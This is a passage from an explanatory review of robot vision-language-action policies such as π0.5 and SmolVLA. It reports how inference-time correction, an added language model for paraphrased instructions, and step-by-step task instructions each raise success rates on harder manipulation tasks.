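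Zhang and colleagues improved π0.5 without retraining it. At each of the small steps that produce a movement, they calculate how much each of the two routes contributes, by blocking it and seeing how the prediction changes. They then correct the prediction:

corrected v = v + a × (effect of the route through the image) − b × (effect of the direct route)

Setting b to 1 removes the direct route's effect entirely, while a controls how much to strengthen the route that finds the object in the picture. On tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, with little loss on the original tasks. The method can only strengthen a connection that already exists, so it probably wouldn't help a policy like π0, whose attention no longer follows the object.

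To handle paraphrased instructions, Yin and Zhang added a separate language model that reads the instruction without seeing the image, and trained a new action expert to use its output. They used no paraphrases in training. Success with reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. π0.5 had less to gain and rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%. Just adding the second language model to VLA-Adapter, while still feeding the instruction in the old way, brought almost no improvement.

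Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and give it easier instructions. When Xu and Wu issued the steps of a fully specified task one at a time instead of all at once, π0-FAST's success rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps added another 12 percentage points for π0.5 and 6 for Cosmos3-Edge. A language model could turn "clear the table" into such steps, as in SayCan. It would also have to detect when each step was finished. The simulator did this for Xu and Wu, and Bang and colleagues' results suggest language models can do it fairly well. But this arrangement fails if the policy doesn't follow its commands, for example if the planner correctly infers that someone wants the milk but the arm reaches for the ketchup.
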